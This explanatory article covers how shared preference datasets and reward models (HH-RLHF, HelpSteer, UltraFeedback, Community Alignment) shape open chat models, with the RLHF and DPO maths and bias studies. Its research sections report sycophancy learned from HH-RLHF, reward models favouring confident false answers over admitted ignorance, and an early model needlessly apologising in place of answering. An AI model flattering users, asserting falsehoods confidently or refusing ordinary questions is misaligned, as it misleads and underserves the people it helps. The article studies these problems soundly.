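# Shared Preference Datasets and Reward Models in Open Chat Models

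## How preference data and reward models shape a chat model

An open-weight chat model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Most developers of these models rely on a few public resources for data on which answers people prefer, rather than collecting their own. These resources are preference datasets, which give a better and a worse answer to each prompt; ratings written by another language model; and reward models, which give any answer a numerical score. A bias in one of these resources, such as a preference for long answers, can pass to every model trained on it. Reuse is therefore one possible explanation for why chat models from different organisations are similar.

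### From base model to assistant

Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes the usual path to a chat model. It starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents. In an example from the book, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It adds the name George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

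Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns a pretrained model into a chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to predict example answers token by token, so that it learns to respond to a question instead of extending it. Preference training follows, using comparisons between whole answers to teach the model which are better. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model fitted to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 more. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

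Post-training recipes have since grown longer. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November 2026, Lambert (2026) describes how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became central in 2025, and how several developers now train many specialist models and merge their skills into one. These recipes still include preference training. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that the final stage of DeepSeek R1 mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences, and that Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model of late 2025, goes through SFT, preference training and then checkable problems. Where specialists teach a final model, a preference dataset used to train one of them could also influence the final model indirectly.

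Much of the reuse is due to cost. Human comparisons cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and Lambert adds that data vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. New teams therefore tend to skip human collection and use AI feedback (judgements made by a language model) or a reward model that someone else has released.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The mark is relative, so the chosen answer may be wrong as long as the rejected one was worse. The pair is also evidence for any other feature that sets the chosen answer apart. If the better explanation was also longer and full of bullet points, the pair is evidence for length and bullet points too. Labellers often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but training commonly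 reduces this to which answer they chose.

A reward model turns such choices into scores. Its builders typically copy the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on a preference dataset. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

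where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even split between raters. A lead of 2 means that about 88% of them would choose A. Training minimises, over all pairs in the dataset,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training mostly corrects the pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the chat model trained on those scores.

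A reward model reduces everything a rater might care about to a single score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists further problems: preferences shift with context and framing, drift over time, and at high complexity can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce.

### Training against a reward

Once a reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. Pushed without limit, this would carry the model into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting point. The quantity to maximise is

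average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The policy is the chat model being trained, and the reference is the model it started from, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. The number β sets the weight on staying near the reference, so a smaller β lets training move the policy further from it to increase reward.

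The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form. Fix a prompt, require the probabilities of all answers to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. Then log policy(y) equals log reference(y) plus r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer y. Exponentiating gives

policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the original model. Each answer is weighted by its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

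Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a shortcut through this formula. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around: if the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward can be written in terms of the policy, as β × log(policy/reference) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves

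DPO loss = −log σ(β log(policy(chosen)/reference(chosen)) − β log(policy(rejected)/reference(rejected)))

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model or require sampling answers during training. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. With perfect optimisation on the same pairs, DPO and the two-stage method produce the same policy. In practice the results can differ, because a fixed dataset covers only a small fraction of the answers a model might give.

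### Three routes from a public resource into a model

The simplest way to reuse preference data is to run DPO on someone else's pairs. Rafailov and colleagues anticipated this, noting that developers would like to use public datasets instead of gathering new judgements. The DPO formula assumes that the reference model wrote the answers, but in a public dataset other models wrote them. To address this mismatch, they suggest first training the reference model on the chosen answers. Two developers who do this with the same dataset make their models more alike before preference training begins, because both models learn to imitate the same text.

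A developer can instead train a reward model on the public pairs. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RLHF Workflow* with a mixture of open datasets, reasoning that open-source groups usually cannot afford a steady supply of human feedback. The reward model scored new answers from the chat model in place of human raters, and the team used those scores to make new pairs for DPO.

The remaining route skips the dataset and uses a released reward model as a scorer. The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which the chat model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is kept. A service can do this each time a user asks a question. Developers can also do it during training and use the selected answers as SFT examples, which is called rejection sampling. For Llama 3, Meta used its own reward model only as this kind of filter,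 over six rounds. Developers can also pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one to create training data for DPO.

An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to rate an answer or pick the better of two, can do the same work without special training as a scorer. Its judgments can also be shared as data, as in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ratings by GPT-4.

Models trained with DPO on the same public preference pairs share both the wording of the answers and the judgments of which answer is better. Models whose own answers are scored by the same reward model share only the judgments, because each model trains on answers it wrote itself, known as on-policy data. Lambert reports that on-policy data matters a good deal for the success of preference training, so scoring with a shared reward model, which copies less text, may also be more effective.

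*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for choosing an off-the-shelf reward model. It pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, usually for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. The reward model scores each answer separately and earns a point when the chosen one scores higher, so random scoring gets 50%. The main sections cover ordinary chat, hard chat with deliberately misleading answers, safety and reasoning. Test sets from older preference datasets count at half weight because they are noisy.

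*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test of reward models harder, mostly with unpublished questions from real users. Five of its six domains have one right answer among four, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%, and leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the old benchmark. The benchmark also tests LLMs used as judges. In the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series led with 84.1, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. A small public reward model could thus outscore a far larger general model, which gave developers a practical reason to adopt it. Because the ranking is public, it also steers developers toward the same few reward models.

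Malik and colleagues then tested whether reward models that score well on the benchmark also work well in use. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from one Tülu 3 model, benchmark score and downstream performance correlated at 0.87. Benchmark scores predicted results less well in reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chat models, while some top scorers barely helped because they descended from a different model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a strong reward model rather than use the finished model. If developers follow that advice, they will more often share datasets than reward models for reinforcement learning.

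### What a shared reward does to two models

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. One model gives A with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.2. Both then train against the same reward model, which scores A 2 points higher than B. The formula for the best policy multiplies each model's odds of giving A by exp(2/β).

| | Model 1: probability of A | Model 2: probability of A | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
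|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 1.39 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1.39 |

The last column stays constant because training adds the same amount to both models' log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of A over that of B, so the original difference between them remains. A shared reward makes models more alike by making each of them less varied. At β = 0.5, the two models look more alike only because both are close to certainty, where a fixed difference in log-odds becomes a very small difference in probability.

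Moderate training on a shared reward can leave two models further apart than they were. Suppose two models give A with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01. At β = 1, the same reward raises these to 0.45 and 0.07, so the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.38. The gap closes only under much stronger pressure, such as at β = 0.25, where the probabilities reach about 0.997 and 0.97.

If Model 2 had instead trained at β = 0.5 on a reward that favoured B by 2, its probability of A would have ended below 0.005, compared with 0.98 for Model 1. Strong preference training makes any model more certain, and models trained on the same reward become certain of the same answer.

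Even a small preference can strongly affect a model when β is low. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main reinforcement-learning runs, and at that value a score lead of only 0.2 has the same effect as a lead of 2 at β = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.2 means that 55% of raters would pick A. At the optimum, this small majority becomes a probability of 0.98 in one model and 0.93 in the other. Real runs stop well before the optimum, so these figures show only the direction of change, but they suggest how a slight preference in a dataset could become a fixed habit in a model.

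One domain of RewardBench 2 includes prompts such as "a color of the rainbow", for which red and green are equally correct. It tests whether a reward model's scores differ less among correct answers than between correct and incorrect ones. A reward model that fails this test by scoring red well above green would push every model trained on it towards red. If the two scores are equal, the formula keeps the reference model's balance between red and green, so any difference in that balance between two models remains.

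Actual training can depart from the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, in the common situation where the network cannot represent the ideal policy exactly. With a small β, training then tends to concentrate probability on a few valid answers, even though the reward is the same for all of them. Two models could concentrate on different answers, so that each loses variety without becoming more like the other. Best-of-n selection also departs from the formula. It ignores the size of the score lead and returns A unless all n attempts were B. With four attempts, the two models from the table would return A with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.59. With sixteen, the probabilities would be above 0.99 for the first model and 0.97 for the second. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) confirms that ordinary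 best-of-n in general falls short of the ideal trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference. It still makes the two models alike in the same way as the formula, by bringing both close to always returning A.

### Shared components and shared outcomes

Concern that shared components can lead to similar outcomes is older than chat models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied employers and lenders who all rely on one algorithm, so that an applicant it wrongly rejects has no other employer or lender to turn to. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to different systems that share components. Their component-sharing hypothesis holds that systems built from the same components, such as training data or an underlying model, will produce more similar outcomes and, in particular, fail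 the same people more often.

The measure of shared failures is the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If two lenders each misjudge 10% of applicants, both would misjudge the same 1% by chance, so an observed rate of 3% gives a score of 3. The main experiment used credit records and US census data to train models for two or three related prediction tasks, either all on identical records or each on its own records from the same population. Training on identical records generally produced more shared failures at nearly the same accuracy, though not in every comparison.

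The results for shared pretrained models were less clear. On a task with photographs of faces, Bommasani and colleagues expected models trained from scratch to be the least homogeneous because they shared no pretrained model, but they were the most homogeneous. The researchers suspect that these models all picked up the quirks of the face dataset, the only data they had seen, while broad pretraining protected the others. This conjecture is untested, but it is a reason not to assume that a common base model always does more than a narrow dataset to make systems alike. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that sharing only partly explains homogeneity.

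*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons several models can fail on the same case. Some errors come from randomness in training, and retraining with fresh randomness can remove them. Others come from the shared sample. If a small group of qualified applicants is missing from the data, every model trained on it may reject them, and only more data will help. The proofs concern classifiers with a right answer for each case, which chat seldom has, but the reasoning broadly carries over. If a public preference dataset has no pairs in which a brief answer beats a long one, retraining on it with another random seed will not teach a model when to prefer brevity.

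Two chat models may also give similar answers because the answer is correct, or because they share a base model or SFT examples. So the statement that a preference dataset has made models alike contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the models share the source. For open models, training reports, model cards and released code can establish this if someone also traces indirect paths, since a dataset may enter through a reward model or a filtered copy under another name. These documents show only which datasets and reward models each model's training used.

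The source of the preferences may also be biased, for example toward longer answers. Counting how often the longer answer is chosen is a first step, but it can't establish bias alone because longer answers are sometimes better. A convincing test keeps quality constant, for instance by comparing two versions of an answer with the same content and different lengths, or by having other raters judge the same pairs.

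The hardest thing to show is that the source caused the bias in the models. Verbose models trained on a verbose dataset are weak evidence if their SFT examples were verbose too. Stronger evidence requires training the same starting model twice, once on the full dataset and once with the suspect pairs removed or balanced, and comparing the answers. The design of Bommasani and colleagues suggests a further control, in which two models train on separate samples of judgements from the same population of raters. If they become as similar as two models trained on identical pairs, the cause is a taste the raters share, and the particular dataset matters little. Even when researchers have traced a bias from a dataset into a reward model, as they have for Skywork-Reward, how much of it appears in a chat model depends on β and on what the reference model already tended to write.

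## HH-RLHF and HelpSteer: public datasets of human judgements

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in 2022, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which began in 2023, are two families of human preference data used repeatedly in open post-training. Their annotators, the instructions those annotators received and the answers they saw differ enough that the two could teach a model different habits.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

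HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the two halves separately. For the helpfulness half, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, asking for help with any text-based task. At each turn, the worker picked the more helpful and honest of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer.

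For the harmlessness half, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. The better answer in each pair is therefore the one the worker did not pick, and the conversations become more harmful as they go on. Bai and colleagues came to regret this design, which they believe made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to continue conversations from the better answer.

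Anthropic recruited the workers for HH-RLHF from the freelance site Upwork and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it invited US workers with a "Master" qualification. About 20 people produced some 80% of the early data. Anthropic kept those who wrote well and held varied conversations, assuming good writers would also be good judges, and did not screen anyone on the quality of their choices. It then gave the high-priority tasks to about 30 regulars. Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuition, so much of the dataset reflects the taste of a few dozen people.

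Nearly all the answers came from Anthropic's own models with 52 billion parameters, in three stages:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to act as if it had read sample dialogues with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n selection, usually from 16 answers, with an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning and updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

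Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the worker had marked only the weakest preference.

Anthropic's researchers compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and agreed on only about 63%, where coin flips would give 50%. They called this poor, but suspected that the sample was harder than the rest of the data. Fairly close calls are enough to produce this figure, even if everyone works carefully. If two people each favour the same answer with probability 0.755, they will agree on 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.755 corresponds to a score lead of about 1.1. Random mistakes could also produce the figure, and one label per pair is not enough to distinguish them from close calls.

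### How NVIDIA built HelpSteer

NVIDIA's researchers designed their data in response to such problems. Wang, Zeng and colleagues criticize HH-RLHF for simple prompts, answers from models that are weak by later standards, and limited control over annotators (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). For the first HelpSteer, in November 2023, NVIDIA gave annotators detailed guidelines and a training course, admitted only those who passed trial assignments, and had people review the results.

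In HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate ratings let a developer reward helpfulness without also rewarding length, which is difficult when annotators only choose between two answers. HelpSteer2-Preference, from October 2024, added direct comparisons of 9,125 pairs of answers, with three to five people judging each pair.

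HelpSteer3-Preference followed in March 2025 with 40,476 pairs: 18,638 on general topics, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in 13 languages other than English, and 4,918 on science and mathematics. The prompts came from two public collections of real ChatGPT conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat. Seventeen models generated the answers, two different models for each prompt. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared the answers. Those who worked on science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who worked on code needed experience as software engineers. All annotators could search the web but not use language models, and they explained each choice in a sentence or two.

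NVIDIA then filtered the judgements. It dropped any pair for which an annotator found neither answer valid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even these lay more than two steps apart on the scale. Agreement in the final data is 0.89 by weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. The filter produces part of that agreement, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 63%. The filter also removes questions on which competent people differ, so the remaining judgements are closer to a consensus taste.

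The HelpSteer series has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with credit. To release the data under this licence, NVIDIA chose models whose terms permitted it, signed an agreement with Mistral to use two more, and replaced ChatGPT's turns in the conversations it reused. HH-RLHF is also free for commercial use. OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4, which gives companies a legal reason to keep using the same human data.

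### Who reused the data

HH-RLHF became a test bed for new training methods. Rafailov and colleagues used it for the dialogue experiments in the paper that introduced DPO, and Dong and colleagues trained their reward model on a mixture that included both HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues list HH-RLHF as one source of prompts for the datasets of late 2023, including UltraFeedback, so its prompts have been reused more widely than its labels.

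Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, mixtures that two other teams assembled in late 2024 to train reward models, both contain HelpSteer2. A developer who scores answers with a Skywork reward model is therefore relying indirectly on the judgements of NVIDIA's annotators, even if no training report mentions HelpSteer. NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward on HelpSteer2-Preference and, according to the RLHF Book's lecture on preference data, used the HelpSteer datasets to build its open Nemotron models.

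Data quality helps explain the reuse. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3.3 70B model on several datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark similar to RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 77.3%, compared with 76.3% for INF-ORM-Preference and 73.6% for Skywork-Preference. The best model trained on HelpSteer3 data scored 82.4%. NVIDIA both created the HelpSteer datasets and ran these tests, but the comparison is fair because the models shared a starting point.

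### Length and flattery

The preference for long answers persisted even with better annotators. RM-Bench can detect this preference because it has a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt in three styles: concise, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Wang and colleagues compared a reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English pairs with one trained on its multilingual pairs.

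| Comparison | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Concise correct answer beats concise wrong answer | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise correct answer beats long wrong answer | 59.8% | 78.3% |

The two models do equally well when the right and wrong answers are equally short. When the wrong answer is longer, the English model's accuracy falls most of the way to chance, while the multilingual model's barely drops. Both began as the same Llama model, so the training data must account for most of the difference. The two sets of preference pairs differ in language, prompt source, prompt difficulty, and the company that managed the annotators, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

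Wang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a Llama chat model. On Arena Hard, an automated benchmark of 500 user questions, the chat model's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and to only 69.8 with the multilingual one. The English pairs may be better training data for the skills the benchmark tests. But a developer who chose by this score would pick the English reward model, which is more easily swayed by length.

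HH-RLHF's design also made flattery likely. Workers judged answers to their own messages, so an answer that agreed with the worker's opinion had an advantage. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer an HH-RLHF worker chose. Because of this risk, Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers as an open question. HelpSteer3's annotators judged replies to strangers' prompts, which removes the direct temptation, though they may still favor answers that match their own views.

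### Which features people chose

Researchers who check for length or flattery find only the features they thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds features without a list chosen in advance. It converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector into a few recognisable parts, then expresses the difference through 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model reads pairs with high values of a feature and describes how the answers differ. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits pairs that the model has not seen.

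The last step is a regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × z + γ × length difference)

Here z is the amount of the feature in answer A minus the amount in answer B, and β measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The final term controls for length, so that raters do not appear to prefer lists, for example, only because lists make answers longer.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF but not HelpSteer, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised an answer's chance of winning by 7 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points, as did going along with a violent or illegal request.

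The penalty for uncertainty was often reasonable at the time. In samples, Anthropic's 2022 model repeatedly responds to clear but delicate questions by apologizing for not understanding them, and a worker would be right to prefer almost any real answer. But a reward model can learn to penalize admitting ignorance even when the alternative is false. Bai and colleagues gave their reward models a question about US presidential elections and two answers written by people, one that admitted not knowing and one that gave an official-sounding account with errors in it. The reward models scored the false account much higher. Workers had the same weakness, since they often chose answers with web links that did not work. Movva and colleagues connect the pattern to earlier research in which training on HH-RLHF made models overconfident.

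Across datasets, the named features achieve on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting choices, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF is therefore still undescribed.

Across the datasets, people tend to choose direct, relevant answers and to prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models, Markdown formatting adds 19 points to an answer's chance of winning. Other preferences reverse from one dataset to the next.

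| Feature of the answer | People favour it in | People disfavour it in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit votes, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit votes, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit votes | Community Alignment |
| Refusing an unsafe request | HH-RLHF | LMArena |

PRISM is a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants on values and controversial topics. On LMArena, refusals have the strongest effect, a loss of 31 points. In many of the pairs containing a refusal, one model properly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and visitors usually voted for the answer that complied.

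For this last preference, Movva and colleagues also ran a causal test. They trained a small Llama reward model on LMArena votes, then trained it again after reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. Accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and performance elsewhere did not measurably change. The original labels on this small group of pairs had thus led the reward model to rank unsafe answers above safe ones. The experiment did not test whether the effect carries over to a chat model.

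Conflicts like these limit how much reusing datasets can make models alike. When developers mix datasets, as many do, opposing preferences about humour or refusal may partly cancel out, while shared preferences for directness and lists reinforce each other. If human preference data makes open models similar, the similarity should be easiest to find in format and directness.

Even a preference found in most datasets isn't shared by every annotator. In Community Alignment, an answer loses 48 points when it is written in paragraphs rather than bullet points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled choices will teach a chat model to give all users lists.

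### Choosing only among the answers shown

Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Training on a pair uses only the difference between its answers, so a model can't learn from that pair whether people want a quality that both answers share. If every answer to a question about grief is secular, the dataset contains no information about whether some people would have wanted a religious one, however many people judge the answers.

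In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India on everyday requests such as travel recommendations and help with writing. Participants chose among a standard answer from Llama 3.3 70B and three answers that the researchers had prepared to differ along two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

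People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers in English. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the range the models covered. Each participant's score rests on roughly seven choices per dimension, so chance accounts for some of the spread among people, but it cannot account for the models' answers. In sets of four answers sampled from one model, on average only 15% included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security.

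A second experiment tested the effect on training. Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and made three datasets that differed only in where the answers came from: repeated sampling from one Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, or one Llama model prompted to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". For all three datasets, GPT-4o chose the answer closest to a given value. Fine-tuning on either of the first two datasets, whether by SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, hardly moved a model towards the chosen value, with win rates over the original model close to 50%. With the third dataset, win rates reached about 70 to 90%.

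Collecting answers from many models thus gave little variety, because the models already expressed similar values. HelpSteer3's answers from 17 models may also lack variety, though nobody has tested them this way. The result also makes it harder to blame preference data for the similarity of chat models, because some of that similarity existed before anyone compared the answers, and the comparisons could not correct it.

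Zhang and colleagues used the third method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Annotators held conversations of two to four turns and chose among four answers at each turn. In the first turn, one answer was Llama's ordinary answer and the other three came from the request for diversity. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

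| | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer3-Preference | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 40,476 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | about 30 regulars and a larger pool | more than 6,400 | 3,603 |
| People judging the same case | 1 | 3 to 5 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Source of the answers | Anthropic's 52B models | 17 models | Llama, mostly asked for diverse values |
| Share not in English | 0% | 20% | 66% |

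The method varies answers only in the ways that the request produces. Movva and colleagues found that answers in Community Alignment differ in topic and values but are fairly uniform in style, while those in PRISM differ more in tone and in whether the model engages with the question at all. The added variety can also mislead a reward model. Answers that mention environmental sustainability lose 34 points in Community Alignment. Most annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they objected because sustainability was irrelevant to their question. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

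### Cost and missing instructions

Lambert says a small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers can expect to throw out much of the first batches while they and the vendor work out what they want. Vendors have a limited supply of annotators and serve large or famous customers first, so a new team may have to wait. A team without a working training pipeline may also have its data go out of date before it can use it. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a finished model.

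Companies publish very little of the preference data they buy. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and he names HelpSteer as the closest example.

Developers publish their instructions to annotators even less often. The RLHF Book's lecture gives OpenAI's guide for InstructGPT as one of the first public examples. OpenAI later deleted it, and Lambert recovered a copy. Without the instructions, an outsider who finds a bias in a model can't tell whether the developer asked for it, the annotators introduced it, or training created it.

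HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 are exceptions because both papers include guidance that the annotators received. The HelpSteer3 guidelines make it possible to trace how one instruction may have affected a reward model. NVIDIA asked code annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the code pairs alone. It scored 94.0% on RM-Bench when the better answer was also longer or more heavily formatted, and 52.2% when the worse answer was. On the coding section of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts, it scored 54.8%, close to chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instruction to value comments and style explains the weak coding results. Without the guidelines, a developer using the pairs would probably blame the annotators for these results.

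## UltraFeedback: GPT-4's ratings as training data for open models

UltraFeedback, from October 2023, uses ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas HH-RLHF and HelpSteer use human judgements. It contains rated answers to about 64,000 prompts and became a standard source of preference pairs for the first wave of open models trained with DPO. Some of those models were trained on data that contained two errors.

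### How GPT-4 rated the answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), most of them at Tsinghua University, drew the prompts for UltraFeedback from six public datasets. They took every question in TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the training set of FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. They added 10,000 prompts each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, 20,000 from ShareGPT, and a sample from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. After they removed 48 examples that overlapped with three chat test sets, 63,967 prompts remained.

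The answers came from 17 models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 14 open models, including several sizes of Llama 2 Chat and WizardLM. For each prompt, the team drew four models at random and gave each a short principle to follow, such as one about honesty. Models from one series write in a similar style but differ in quality, so the team hoped including several sizes would keep high scores from going to a single style.

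GPT-4 then judged the answers in two ways. In one, it scored all four answers to a prompt together, rating each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. In the other, it took one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. Developers who later turned the data into preference pairs had to choose which scores to use.

To see whether people shared GPT-4's judgements, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with a given student on 59.7% of pairs on average, about as often as the students agreed with one another (about 56%). Since ties were allowed, random choice would give 33%. GPT-4 did worse on mathematics, logic and code, where the students' verdicts matched an expert's check of the correct answers more closely than GPT-4's did.

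A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the answer that people preferred 66.8% of the time across four other datasets. Adding three of those datasets to its training data raised the figure to 71.0%. On the fourth, WebGPT, which neither version was trained on, the two versions scored almost the same (65.1% and 65.2%).

### From four scores to one preference pair

DPO needs pairs of answers, but UltraFeedback has four scored answers per prompt, so the data has to be converted. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Hugging Face published a chat model and a widely used conversion. They describe using the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen answer and picking the rejected answer at random from the other three. They picked at random, rather than always rejecting the worst answer, because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder task for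 DPO.

This binarized version omits how far apart the two scores were and which criteria made the difference. Suppose answer A scores 5 on three criteria but 3 for truthfulness, while answer B scores 4 on those three and 5 for truthfulness. A has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4.25, so the pair trains a model to prefer the less truthful answer. The DPO loss also treats this pair the same as one in which A beat an answer with a mean of 1.5.

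Reward models often rank UltraFeedback's pairs differently. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open DPO datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm*, using an open reward model called FsfairX. In UltraFeedback and three of the others, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Dong and colleagues had trained FsfairX partly on UltraFeedback, so the check is not fully independent. But *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) found a similar rate, 73.0%, on 500 random UltraFeedback pairs, using a newer Skywork reward model not trained on that dataset. Some of the disagreement must come from near ties, which are common because the rejected answer is picked at random, and some from the reward models' mistakes.

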